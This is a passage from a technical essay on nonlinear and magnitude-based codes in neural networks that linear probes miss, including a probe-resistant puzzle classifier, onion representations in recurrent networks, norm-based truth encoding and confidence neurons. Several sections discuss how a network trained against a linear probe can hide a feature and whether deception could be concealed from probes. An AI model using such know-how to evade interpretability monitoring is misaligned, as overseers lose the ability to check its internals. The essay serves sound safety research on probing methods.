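The solver then compared q₁ with the directions that the linear probes had learned for the other features. The cosine similarity between q₁ and the food direction was 0.874 (an angle of about 29°). The next closest direction was "number", at 0.384. When the solver squared each activation's projection onto the food direction, the result predicted country with an AUROC of 0.976, slightly better than the quadratic probe on eight components.

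The same axis therefore stores two features. A positive projection means the text mentions food, and a negative one means it doesn't. A projection close to zero, on either side, means the text mentions a country. The country feature uses an unsigned projection code, except that its positive class is near zero.

Of the 1,500 texts, 365 mentioned both food and a country, 386 only food, 381 only a country and 368 neither. The two features did not tend to occur together, so co-occurrence does not explain why they share an axis.

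These invented positions on the food axis show how the code works:

| Text mentions | Position | Position squared | Position × sign for food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food only | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Food and a country | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A country only | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | −3 | 9 | 3 |

A threshold at zero separates food from no food. The two kinds of text with a country together average 0, and so do the two kinds without one, so by the equal-means condition a linear probe learns nothing about country. Squaring the position completely separates text with a country from text without one.

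### The same code as an XOR

*Solving the BlueDot puzzle TAIS the velocity ring*, another team's write-up, describes the geometry as an XOR of country with food. The XOR refers to how the network arranges its activations, so it does not contradict the test of the labels, which found that no XOR of two labels matches country.

The invented positions show the connection. Write f = 1 if the text mentions food and −1 if not, and c = 1 if it mentions a country and −1 if not. Every position in the table then equals

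2f − fc

The product fc is −1 when exactly one of the two features is present, so it encodes their XOR. Multiplying the position by f gives 2 − c, from which a linear probe can read country. Squaring the position gives 5 − 4c, which works equally well. To do the multiplication on the real activations, the team took the direction that separated country from no country among food texts, projected every activation onto it and multiplied the result by the sign for food. This raised a linear probe's accuracy on country from 0.43 to 0.93.

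The two accounts therefore agree about the arrangement, though the write-up's term "pure XOR" is too strong. In a pure XOR, the position would be fc alone, which is always 1 or −1, so its square would be 1 for every text and could not predict anything. But the squared position on the food axis predicts country almost perfectly, so the axis must carry food as well as the product fc.

Linear probes work within each part of the data, as in the earlier example of lies about history and chemistry. One probe can detect mentions of a country in food texts, and another, pointing the opposite way, can detect them in the other texts. With the positions in the table, a probe trained only on food texts would put its threshold near 2. It would then label every non-food text as mentioning a country, and would give higher scores to those that don't mention one than to those that do. Two linear probes would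 be enough for anyone who knew to split the data by food. To anyone who didn't, the result would look like a direction that doesn't transfer. In a search for deception, researchers may not know which feature to split by.

### A second dimension

Another solver found that two dimensions describe the code better than one. This solver trained probes that first compressed the 64 numbers into one or two. The probes predicted country with 94.7% accuracy from one number and 97.3% from two, and the two-number probe was about as accurate as one that used all 64.

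In the resulting plane, country texts lie in the middle and the others surround them. The angle around the center predicts food and sentiment with about 98% accuracy each, but predicts country no better than guessing. Distance from the center indicates country, which makes this a norm code confined to a plane.

A single axis works nearly as well because the geometry is like that of a dartboard, which looks like a line with the bullseye in its middle when seen from the edge. So it is only approximately true that all the information about country lies on the food axis.

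### Whether the network uses the distance

These probes show that country can be decoded from the activations, but not that the network uses it this way. The solver who found the plane tested this by moving activations towards or away from the center while leaving their angle and the other 62 dimensions unchanged. Moving the activations of texts without a country inwards changed the network's answer on country 82.1% of the time, and moving those of country texts outwards changed it 99.2% of the time. The other seven answers changed in about 1% of cases. When the solver replaced every text's position in the plane with the average position, accuracy on country fell to 50.1%, while accuracy on the other features fell by at most about two percentage points.

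*Solving the BlueDot puzzle TAIS the velocity ring* reports a similar result from a different method, distributed alignment search, which looks for a part of the activation that controls a chosen output. The search found a single coordinate at this layer, and copying its value from one text's activation to another's changed the network's outputs. Together, these experiments are strong evidence that the network uses the code.

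The next layer can read the distance because it also has a ReLU. In one dimension, two units are enough:

|p| = ReLU(p) + ReLU(−p)

One unit responds when the position p is positive and the other when it is negative, and their sum is the distance from zero. The network needs more units in the plane. Each of the 16 units that matter most for country stays at zero on one side of a line and grows as the activation moves past it. The units grow in different outward directions, so their sum approximates the distance from the center.

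Country is therefore hard to read linearly at only one of the three layers tested. In the XOR account, linear probes at three successive layers had accuracies of 0.99, 0.43 and 0.96. A probe can score below 0.5 on new texts without having found anything real, because when the class averages match over the whole dataset, any small difference between them in the training texts is reversed in the test texts. Someone who probed every layer would have found country easily.

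### How the code may have arisen

The case would be more worrying if the network had developed this code while learning only to classify text. BlueDot says it trained the model to predict the eight features simultaneously, but doesn't say what else the training rewarded or penalized. One solver wrote, without giving a source, that the training was ordinary. Another expected that BlueDot had trained the network against a linear probe at this layer. The team behind the XOR account noted that their layer-by-layer results describe how the network behaves, not how it acquired its weights.

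The computation inside the layer makes it look unlikely that ordinary training produced it. Before the ReLU, a linear probe can still read country, almost entirely from 53 of the 64 neurons. A probe on those 53 alone is 98.1% accurate, compared with 47.6% for the other 11. But the 53 neurons are negative for nearly every text, so the ReLU sets them to zero and removes the linear copy. The distance code is also present before the ReLU and survives it. The next layer then has to make country linearly readable again.

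If training rewarded only correct answers, there is no obvious explanation for why the network would remove a usable copy of a feature and rebuild it one layer later. A penalty on linear readability at exactly this layer would explain it. Training against a linear probe can leave information readable only nonlinearly, because the network can make the probe fail by giving the classes the same average activation. BlueDot might instead have trained many networks normally and picked an unusual one, in which case it would be a poor guide to what usually happens.

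The solver who found the food axis suggested that the network put two features on it to save space, but this is a weak explanation because the layer had 64 neurons for eight features and 53 of those neurons stayed at zero for nearly every text. Reusing an axis would be one way for a network to store more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition.

The puzzle proves that a trained network can store a feature in a form that linear probes miss at one layer, and can use that form to produce its answers. Even apart from the doubt about the training, it is little evidence that large language models do this on their own. Each layer of BlueDot's classifier replaces the output of the one before, so a single ReLU could remove every linear trace of country. A transformer's residual stream keeps what earlier layers wrote, so a feature would be hidden from linear probes in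 this way only if the model cancelled the linear copy or never wrote one.

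## Recurrent networks that store order by size

BlueDot may have trained its classifier specifically to defeat linear probes, but the networks in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) were trained only on a simple memory task. The smallest ones still stored what they remembered in a form that linear probes could hardly read.

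A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time and stores all its information about the sequence in a single activation of fixed size, the hidden state. Each of these networks read one to nine random symbols from a set of 30, then a marker, and then had to output the same symbols in the same order. It could not look back at the input, so the hidden state had to record the symbols and their order. During output, each symbol the network produced became its next input.

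Csordás and colleagues trained five recurrent networks at each of six sizes, with hidden states of 48 to 1,024 numbers. The smallest networks repeated 95% of new sequences correctly, those with 64 numbers repeated 97%, and all the larger ones repeated 100%. In the small networks, the direction of a hidden-state component identified a symbol, and the component's size identified the symbol's position. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network reads it one layer at a time.

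### How a gate gives each position a size

The networks were gated recurrent units, or GRUs. A GRU updates each entry of its hidden state with the rule

new entry = (1 − z) × old entry + z × candidate

The network uses the new symbol and the old state to compute a candidate value and a gate z between 0 and 1. The candidate replaces the old entry when z = 1, and the old entry stays when z = 0.

In the networks with 64 numbers, all the gates closed gradually and together as the input went on. Suppose they are at 1, 0.1 and 0.01 for three successive symbols. The first symbol enters at full size. The second enters at 0.1, and the same step shrinks the first to 0.9. The third enters at 0.01 and shrinks the other two by 1%. The final sizes are 0.891, 0.099 and 0.01, which is close to 1, 0.1 and 0.01. (This leaves out the candidate's dependence on the old state.)

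In the largest networks, each gate instead closed sharply, and different gates closed at different times, so different entries of the hidden state stored different positions.

### Peeling off one symbol at a time

Round the sizes to 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and let the symbols A, B and C have the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The sequence B, C, B then gives the hidden state

1 × (0, 1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 0, 1) + 0.01 × (0, 1, 0) = (0, 1.01, 0.1)

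The output layer picks the symbol whose direction dominates. The network then receives that symbol as input, so it can subtract the symbol at the right size and expose the next one.

| Hidden state | Output | What the network subtracts |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1.01, 0.1) | B | 1 × B |
| (0, 0.01, 0.1) | C | 0.1 × C |
| (0, 0.01, 0) | B | 0.01 × B |

The sizes need not shrink this fast. Csordás and colleagues also built a simplified model in which each symbol is 0.4 times the size of the one before. Even if all the later symbols were identical, their combined size would be less than 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + … ≈ 0.67 times that of the first symbol, so the first would still be larger than the rest together. The same is true for any ratio below one half. All five trained copies of the simplified model repeated every test sequence correctly.

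### Why probes struggle with it

The classes in an onion representation have different means, unlike those in a norm code. The average component along B's direction is 0.1 larger for sequences with B in second place than for sequences with C there. A linear probe can learn this difference, but the first symbol's contribution varies along the same directions and is ten times larger.

The problem is easiest to see with two symbols, plus and minus, that point in opposite directions along one axis:

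| First symbol | Second symbol | State |
|---|---|---|
| minus | minus | −1.1 |
| minus | plus | −0.9 |
| plus | minus | 0.9 |
| plus | plus | 1.1 |

A threshold at zero classifies the first symbol perfectly. The second symbol's value alternates along the axis, so a linear score has an AUROC of only 0.75. A quadratic probe can't separate the two classes because a quadratic curve crosses a threshold at most twice, and this pattern requires three crossings. A third symbol at size 0.01 would require seven crossings. But anyone who knows the first symbol can subtract its contribution and then recover the second with a threshold at zero.

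The probes that Csordás and colleagues trained on the networks with 64 numbers gave results consistent with order being stored by size. A linear probe that had to give the whole sequence at once was right 1% of the time, and a small neural network 4%. A probe that predicted the dominant symbol, subtracted it at a learned size and repeated the process was right 97% of the time. The linear probe may have read the first symbol well and failed on the rest, since only a fully correct sequence counted as right. The network's output layer is also linear, so each symbol must be linearly readable when the network is about to output it.

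### Editing the hidden state

The successful probe does a lot of computation itself, so its success is weak evidence about how the network reads its memory. Csordás and colleagues therefore edited the hidden state and had the unchanged network generate its output from the edited version. They counted an edit as successful only if the network output exactly the intended sequence.

Two kinds of edit assumed a linear format, in which each position has its own subspace (a set of directions). For the first, the researchers used a variant of distributed alignment search, the method from the XOR account of BlueDot's classifier, to look for a rotation of the hidden state that put different positions in different coordinates. They then replaced one position's coordinates with those from another sequence. For the second, they looked for a subspace for each pair of neighboring symbols.

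The magnitude-based edit copies nothing from another sequence. To replace the symbol at position j, it computes

new state = old state + sⱼ × (v_new − v_old)

Each symbol has one learned vector v for all positions. The size sⱼ depends on the position through an exponential and a linear term, and each entry of the hidden state has its own learned sizes.

| Numbers in the hidden state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
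|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear edit, one symbol | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Linear edit, pairs of symbols | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Magnitude-based edit | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |
| Linear probe, whole sequence | 1% | 1% | 31% | 89% | 97% | 99% |

Only the magnitude-based edit worked in networks of the two smallest sizes. Its accuracy at 64 numbers fell from 87% to 21% when the exponential and linear factors were both fixed at 1, which prevented the edit from learning how magnitude changes with position.

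The linear edits might have failed because the search method doesn't work on such a small hidden state. To check, Csordás and colleagues trained networks that received a blank input while producing output, instead of the last symbol they had produced. With a hidden state of 64 numbers, these networks repeated every sequence correctly, and the linear edit for pairs worked 95% of the time. A linear probe recovered 89% of sequences, while the magnitude-based edit worked only 41% of the time.

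This comparison also shows that a small hidden state is not enough to produce an onion representation. The network needs the feedback that makes peeling possible, too. Csordás and colleagues attribute the onion format to lack of space, because they count about 300 combinations of symbol and position, far more than 64 dimensions can keep fully separate. But the networks without feedback fitted the same information into 64 numbers in a mostly linear form.

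### What the edits establish

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that an internal state represents something only if it carries information, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong. The edits test all three conditions, because they make the hidden state record a symbol that was never in the input, and the network then outputs that symbol.

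A successful edit can still mean little if its form is too flexible. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, a mapping with no limit on its nonlinearity can match any algorithm perfectly to any neural network. Its experiments came close to a perfect match even on networks with random weights. The magnitude-based edit is far more restricted. For a hidden state of 64 numbers, it has 2,176 learned values and can only add a rescaled difference between two symbols.

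The right-hand side of the table gives a better reason for caution, because the magnitude-based edit works 94% of the time in the largest networks, which demonstrably keep each position in a separate subspace. Csordás and colleagues suggest that because each entry has its own sizes, the edit can imitate entries that switch off at different positions. The edit's success alone therefore doesn't show that a network uses an onion representation. In the small networks, the case for one also depends on the failure of the linear edits and on the gates closing together. If entries shrink at different rates, a symbol's direction changes somewhat from one position to the next, so the networks may not store order by size alone.

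### A spiral in a network that repeats words

In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) found such a change of direction in an LSTM (another gated recurrent network) that repeats English words one phoneme, or speech sound, at a time. They isolated each phoneme's contribution by subtracting the hidden state before it from the hidden state after it.

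The norm of each phoneme's contribution fell with position, as in an onion representation, but its direction also turned. A phoneme's contributions were similar at neighboring positions and nearly perpendicular at distant ones, a pattern Momeni and colleagues call a spiral. Edits that combined shrinking with rotation turned real words into the intended invented ones 72% of the time, compared with 63% for the original onion edit. For turning invented words into real ones, the figures were 93% and 90%. The onion edit did much worse from the fourth position onward, where the sizes are small and close together. Linear edits with one subspace per position almost always failed. These results come from a single trained network.

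Rotation makes it easier for a linear probe to tell positions apart. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) uses a general format that combines a vector for each symbol with a vector for its position. A linear readout can recover every symbol if the position vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. In a pure onion representation, the position vectors are the numbers 1, 0.1 and 0.01, which are multiples of one another. In a spiral, the position vectors also rotate, and if they rotate far enough, each position has its own direction. The onion and linear formats could therefore be two ends of a range. Zhang and McCoy trained recurrent networks with hidden states of 256 numbers to copy or reverse six symbols, and fitted a linear probe for each position. The probes were nearly perfect on the simplest design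 but less accurate at some positions in GRUs and LSTMs.

Momeni and colleagues also looked for the pattern in people, using 59 electrodes in the auditory cortex of nine patients who listened to short sentences. The response changed less from one phoneme to the next later in a word, with a rank correlation of −0.38. Later phonemes are usually easier to predict, and predictable sounds evoke weaker responses, but the decline remained when the researchers compared phonemes of similar predictability. The recordings can't establish whether the brain uses this decline to keep track of order.

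### Whether transformers do the same

A transformer has less need for an onion representation because it can attend to the activations of every earlier token and doesn't have to pack a whole sequence into one vector. Csordás and colleagues didn't test transformers, but they suspect similar codes could arise there because language models have to fit an enormous number of features into a comparatively small residual stream.

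Two years later, there is still no clear case. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists the onion format only for GRUs. Geiger, who also worked on the onion study, wrote with Harding and Icard in 2025 that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a causally relevant variable nonlinearly.

Studies of how language models keep track of order have mostly found linear structure. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) closely approximated activations in seven language models with the same format of combined vectors that Zhang and McCoy use. By editing an activation for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they could make a model behave as if the lawyer were the clever one. An onion representation is a special case of this format, so the close fit doesn't rule one out. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions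 Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) provides more specific evidence. It examined how attention links items in a list and found that their order usually occupied a subspace of two or three dimensions. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that this kind of order signal becomes weak and diffuse in the middle of a list, and that models don't rely on it alone. The order information there seems more likely to be fading than hidden in another format.

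A simpler idea is that a transformer might record each token's position in the length of its activation. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) proposed this for transformers that receive no explicit position information. Attention at later positions averages over more tokens, which tends to shorten the result. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy, 2025) tested the idea on small transformers. In models that had learned to reverse strings of digits, activation length ordered between 53% and 98% of position pairs correctly, depending on the layer (chance is 50%). Cosine similarity, which ignores length, ordered 82% to 99% correctly.

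Even if large transformers can form onion representations, the format seems poorly suited to deception. Csordás and colleagues point out that it works for recalling a sequence in order or in reverse, but not for retrieving an arbitrary item at any time. A model that was deceiving someone would presumably need access to that fact throughout its answer. If the fact were the largest component, a linear probe could read it. If it were smaller, the model would have to remove the larger components whenever it needed the fact.

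Normalisation layers would not prevent the format, because they remove a vector's overall length but keep the relative sizes of its components, which an onion representation depends on. Scaling (0, 1.01, 0.1) to norm 1 gives about (0, 0.995, 0.099), in which B is still about ten times as large as C. Normalisation can also help with peeling. After the network subtracts the first B, the state is (0, 0.01, 0.1), and scaling it to norm 1 raises C to about 0.995. Csordás and colleagues included LayerNorm in their successful probe because it made training much faster.

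Numerical precision is a more serious limit. Language models often run in bf16, a 16-bit number format in which neighboring values just above 1 are about 0.008 apart. Adding 0.001 to 1 therefore changes nothing, so a fourth symbol at one tenth the size of the third would be lost in any entry near 1. Csordás and colleagues nevertheless found that their networks learned onion representations easily in bf16, possibly because many entries carried the same symbol and their rounding errors averaged out. They don't know how many symbols the format can hold. In a transformer, the limit should be stricter in later layers, because values in the residual stream grow with depth and bf16 spaces larger values further apart.

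## A small transformer that marks falsehood by vector length

A normalisation layer removes differences in vector length, but it can turn them into differences in direction, which a linear probe can detect. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in a one-layer transformer that learned to distinguish true statements from false ones. Before normalisation, false statements produce longer vectors than true ones. No linear probe can separate the two kinds at that stage, but one can separate them perfectly after normalisation.

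They wanted to explain why linear probes for truth, such as those of Marks and Tegmark, work on large language models at all. Nobody labels the training text as true or false, so it isn't obvious why a model would learn the distinction or how it would compute it.

### Why tracking truth lowers the loss

Each training text has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. If each word is one token, "France Paris Italy Rome" would be an example. Every subject has one correct attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes in a text are correct. Otherwise both are random.

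The first attribute therefore gives away how predictable the second one is. After "France Paris Italy", the next token is almost certainly "Rome". After "France Tokyo Italy", it could be anything. When there are many possible attributes, a network that has memorised the facts and also knows which kind of text it is reading saves, on average,

−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits on the fourth token. This is 1 bit when half the texts are true and 0.08 bits when 99% are, so the incentive is weak when falsehoods are rare.

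Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that ordinary text puts the same training pressure on language models, because true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. They call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. They tested it on 2,913 news articles in which annotators had judged whether each event mentioned was real. Of the judgments marked as certain, 2.09% were negative. Two events from the same article were both judged negative 0.09% of the time, about twice the 0.044% expected if the judgments were independent.

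This is weak support for the hypothesis, because the figures show that denials cluster, not that false statements do. Labels of this kind record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so a correct report that a minister did not resign is labelled negative.

### How the terms cancel

Ravfogel and colleagues first analysed a version of the network simple enough to work out by hand. Each token has its own coordinate for when the network reads it and another for when the network predicts it, and each position in the text has a coordinate too. Attention is fixed so that every token takes a plain average over itself and the tokens before it. Training changes only the value matrix, a table of weights that determines what each token contributes to the average.

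After training, a subject adds its correct attribute to the predictions and subtracts itself from the reading coordinates. An attribute adds the subject it belongs to and subtracts itself from the predictions. With e for reading coordinates and u for predicting coordinates, the contributions of "France" and "Rome" are

France: −α₁ e(France) + β₁ u(Paris)

Rome: α₂ e(Italy) − β₂ u(Rome)

where α₁, α₂, β₁ and β₂ are positive numbers. The false statement "France Rome" gives the sum

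−α₁ e(France) + α₂ e(Italy) + β₁ u(Paris) − β₂ u(Rome)

These are four different coordinates, so nothing cancels and the squared norm is α₁² + α₂² + β₁² + β₂². For the true statement "France Paris", the terms fall on the same two coordinates with opposite signs:

(α₂ − α₁) e(France) + (β₁ − β₂) u(Paris)

The squared norm is now only (α₂ − α₁)² + (β₁ − β₂)². Subtracting it from the squared norm for the false statement gives

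‖false‖² − ‖true‖² = 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂

which is always positive. If all four coefficients are 1, the true statement leaves nothing at all, with a squared norm of 0, and the false one has a squared norm of 4.

The network uses a norm code, meaning that it marks falsehood by a vector's length rather than by a dedicated coordinate. The false pairs "France Rome" and "Japan Cairo", for example, produce vectors that lie on entirely different coordinates but have the same length.

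### Why no linear probe can read it yet

Swapping the attributes of two true statements, "France Paris" and "Italy Rome", gives two false ones, "France Rome" and "Italy Paris". Each statement's vector is the sum of one part that depends on the subject and one that depends on the attribute. The two true vectors contain the same four parts as the two false vectors, so both pairs have the same sum.

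A linear probe's scores for the two true statements must then add up to the same total as its scores for the two false ones. If the probe scored both true statements above its threshold and both false ones below, the totals would differ. So no linear probe can classify all four correctly.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove, in the first half of a theorem, that without normalisation no linear separator exists between true and false statements in the network's output at the attribute token. The theorem rules out only perfect separation. But if all facts are equally common and the false attributes are random, the two classes have the same mean, so by the equal-means condition a fitted logistic probe would do no better than guessing.

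### How normalisation makes it readable

The second half of the theorem is that a linear separator does exist with normalisation, provided that α₁α₂ + β₁β₂ is not zero. To see why in two dimensions, suppose one class consists of the vectors (5, 1) and (5, −1), and the other of (5, 3) and (5, −3).

| Class | Before | Norm | After dividing by the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, ±1) | 5.10 | (0.98, ±0.20) |
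| B | (5, ±3) | 5.83 | (0.86, ±0.51) |

Before normalization, both classes have the mean (5, 0), and the first coordinate is 5 for every vector, so a probe can't use it to separate the classes. Dividing each vector by its norm shrinks that coordinate more in the longer vectors. It becomes 0.98 in class A and 0.86 in class B, so a threshold at 0.92 separates them.

Without the constant coordinate, the vectors would be (0, ±1) and (0, ±3), and dividing by length would turn both classes into (0, ±1). But the coordinate shouldn't be too large. If it were 50 instead of 5, it would become 0.9998 in one class and 0.9982 in the other, and a little noise would hide the difference.

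In the toy model, the coordinate for the second position does this job, since it is 1 in every text. The attribute's own reading coordinate is also 1. Attention averages over two tokens, which halves their contributions and divides the squared norm of their sum by four. If the four coefficients are again 1 and the small contributions from the positions cancel, the squared norm of the whole vector is 2 for a true statement and 3 for a false one. After normalisation, the position coordinate is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 for true statements and 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 for false ones. (The published proof leaves out the halving when it computes these norms. That exaggerates the gap but doesn't affect whether a separator exists.)

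The effect also occurs in other networks. Ni, Guo and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization* that a network with only linear layers and LayerNorm, three neurons wide, can fit any true/false labeling of a finite set of points if it has enough layers. In their first example, an XOR, all the points start at a height of 0.5, and dividing each point by its norm gives the two classes different heights. Truth in the toy model is similar to XOR because it depends on whether the subject and attribute match, not on either one alone.

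### What the network gains from the length

The network needs the truth signal at the second subject, where it predicts the second attribute. A true first statement also makes the vector there shorter, so dividing by the norm strengthens the prediction. The score of the correct attribute is about 0.27 after a true statement and 0.24 after a false one, with all four coefficients at 1 and the position terms again left out. Some neurons in large language models adjust confidence in a similar way.

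Besides length, a leftover prediction also lowers the confidence. After "France Tokyo Italy", the prediction of "Paris" has not cancelled, and its score exactly equals that of "Rome". Ravfogel and colleagues prove that this tie occurs after a false statement in their construction, assuming that the second subject is new and that the false attribute doesn't belong to it. After a true statement, the correct attribute scores clearly higher than the others.

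### How training produces the cancellation

In a further simplified setting without position coordinates, Ravfogel and colleagues show that three large training steps are enough to produce the structure:

1. The first step, on predicting the first attribute, links each subject to its correct attribute.
2. The second step, on the same task, makes each subject subtract itself. After normalisation, anything else in the vector lowers the score of the prediction, so removing the subject's own coordinate helps.
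3. The third step is on predicting the second attribute. The remains of the first statement only get in the way of this, so the first attribute learns to cancel them.

Almost all of the useful training signal in these steps comes from true texts. The network learns to remove what a true statement leaves behind, and the same operation fails on a false statement. At least in this setting, the vector length that marks falsehood is a by-product of learning to do this.

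This fits awkwardly with the co-occurrence hypothesis, because it means the simplified network needs no false texts. Ravfogel and colleagues found that the code developed even when every training text was true. But when they also let the network learn its attention, still using only true texts, it learned to attend only to the current token. This is an easier way to remove the first statement, and it leaves no truth signal. False texts presumably matter in more flexible networks because training on them rewards continued attention to the first statement.

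### Networks trained without the simplifications

The main experiments used networks that also learned their embeddings (the initial token vectors) and attention. These networks had one to three attention layers, with RMSNorm and no other processing between them. The standard version had one layer and activations of 256 numbers. Its training data had 512 subjects and 512 attributes, and 99% of the texts were true. Throughout training, the researchers fitted logistic probes to tell true texts from false ones, using equal numbers of each.

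The network learned in two phases. It memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches of 128 texts. At that stage, it predicted the memorised attribute with a probability near 1 even when the first statement was false. A linear probe at the second subject suddenly began to work only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million texts. At about the same time, the network became less confident in the memorised attribute after false statements.

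The central prediction held in these networks. The linear probe did no better than always guessing one class before RMSNorm, but it succeeded afterward. The learned embeddings also suggested that a subject and its correct attribute nearly cancel when averaged, because the two had roughly opposite values along the direction in which the embeddings varied most.

Ravfogel and colleagues describe the true texts as more spread out before normalisation, but by their own derivation those texts should have the shorter vectors. The mismatch may be a wording error, and normalisation could separate the classes either way.

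Making falsehoods rarer delayed the second phase but didn't prevent it, even when only one text in a thousand was false. When no texts were false, the truth signal never appeared. In four of five three-layer networks, the signal arose first at the attribute token, and the second layer then copied it to the second subject as an ordinary linear feature.

The researchers then trained small but more standard transformers on English sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts such as which language a person speaks. They paired each sentence with another of the same truth value, using one kind of fact at a time. The same two phases appeared, and by the end of training the last layer separated true from false almost perfectly. This supports the account of when a truth signal develops, but it is weaker evidence about vector length because the comparison before and after normalisation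 comes from the attention-only networks.

In all these experiments, "true" means only that an attribute is the usual one for its subject in the training data. If most training texts gave Sydney as the capital of Australia, "Sydney" would cancel and "Canberra" would leave the longer vector. The false attributes are random, whereas real falsehoods are usually plausible. The four-token networks also have only one kind of fact to learn. Finally, the network detects when a text it is reading departs from what it has memorised, but it never lies itself, so its behaviour may have little to do with how a model would represent its own deception.

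### Evidence from pretrained language models

Ravfogel and colleagues tested two of their predictions on Llama-3-8B. The first was that false context should make the model less likely to answer correctly. After two false sentences about which languages people speak, the probability of the correct word in the next sentence was about 4.55 times lower than after two true ones. A model that only imitated the pattern of its context would show the same drop, so the result doesn't establish that Llama-3-8B has a truth signal.

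The second prediction was that the model uses a linear truth direction. A linear classifier separated true from false sentences with over 95% accuracy in all the middle and late layers. The researchers also subtracted the average false activation from the average true one at layer 11 and added three times the result to the model's activations. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false context. The result is good evidence that the direction affects the model's predictions, but the model could have learned such a direction without encoding truth by length.

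To study the learning phases, they used copies of Pythia-6.9B that its developers had saved during training and released. They gave each copy statements whose context was either all true or all false. The entropy gap in the table is how much more uncertain the model was about the last word when the context was false.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | AUROC of linear probe for context | Entropy gap |
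|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 | 0.219 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.67 | 0.286 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 | 0.355 |
| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.80 | 0.421 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 | 0.518 |

The two phases overlapped much more than in the small networks. The probe was already improving while the model was still memorising facts, perhaps because new facts appear throughout a real model's training. But the entropy gap kept widening late in training, when memorisation had slowed.

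Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalisation, the part of the mechanism that matters most for magnitude codes, made truth linearly readable in Pythia. The signal instead grew gradually over many layers. They present the toy model as one way a truth direction can arise and expect large models to use others as well.

A later test also found activation length to be a weak signal of truth. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, projected activations from a middle layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B onto a plane defined by the two main directions in which matched true and false sentences differed. On CounterFact, the signed position along the first direction had an AUROC of 0.795, while the length of the projection had an AUROC of 0.560. The test measured length only within this plane, so the length of the whole activation could still differ between true and false sentences.

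In all 14 small models that Vicidomini compared, truth was easier to read from the attention output than from the feed-forward output at the layer where the truth signal peaked. This is compatible with the toy model, in which attention brings the subject and attribute together. But truth was already linearly readable in the attention output of the 14 models, which came after many normalisations, so we can't tell from this comparison whether a difference in length came first.

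### Where to attach the probe

In the toy model, a researcher who probed the raw residual stream would conclude that the network has no linear representation of truth, while one who probed the normalised copy would find an almost perfect one. Both would be right about the vector they measured. Results for BlueDot's classifier similarly depended on the layer, since linear probes failed at one layer even though country was easy to read just before and just after it.

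The normalised vector isn't always the better choice, because normalisation erases uniform scaling of the vector, which a probe could detect in the raw stream. Researchers who suspect a magnitude code therefore need to try probes on both, which takes little extra work once they have saved the raw activations. The division is the step of normalisation that matters here. A linear probe can absorb the learned constants and LayerNorm's subtraction of the average into its weights, but not the division, because the norm differs from token to token.

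The choice of layer can also matter because context can change the direction that separates true from false activations more in some layers than in others. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, compared the difference between true and false activations with and without a passage of context, in four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. Context generally made the difference longer, which should help a linear probe. But the differences with and without context were nearly perpendicular in early layers and most closely aligned in the middle layers. A probe trained on bare statements at an early layer would therefore probably fail on statements with context.

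The toy model makes pure norm codes somewhat less worrying for safety. The steady component that lets later layers use the vector's overall length also makes that length linearly readable after normalisation, so a probe on the normalised copy might find it.

The conversion is much less reliable when the code occupies only a small part of a large activation. In the two-coordinate example, the squared second coordinate is 1 in one class and 9 in the other, and nothing else affects the norm. Suppose thousands of other coordinates add between 900 and 1,100 to the squared norm, depending on the token. The difference of 8 would then barely affect the division, and the feature would stay as hard for a linear probe to read as before.

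## Neurons that set confidence through vector length

The clearest known use of vector length in pretrained language models is to set how confident a prediction is. A few neurons in the last layer, called entropy neurons or confidence neurons, add length to the residual stream without favoring any particular next word, and the final normalisation layer then shrinks everything else. The entropy of a prediction measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible next words, so high entropy means low confidence. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out this mechanism in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*.

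A neuron here is one unit of a feed-forward layer, the part of a transformer that processes each token separately. It computes a single number from the residual stream, multiplies a fixed vector by it and adds the result to the stream. Its output therefore lies along the same line for every input.

### From the residual stream to probabilities

After the last layer, the model normalises the residual stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row of weights for every token in the vocabulary. Each row gives a weighted sum, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities:

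pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but shrinking all the logits by the same factor makes them more even.

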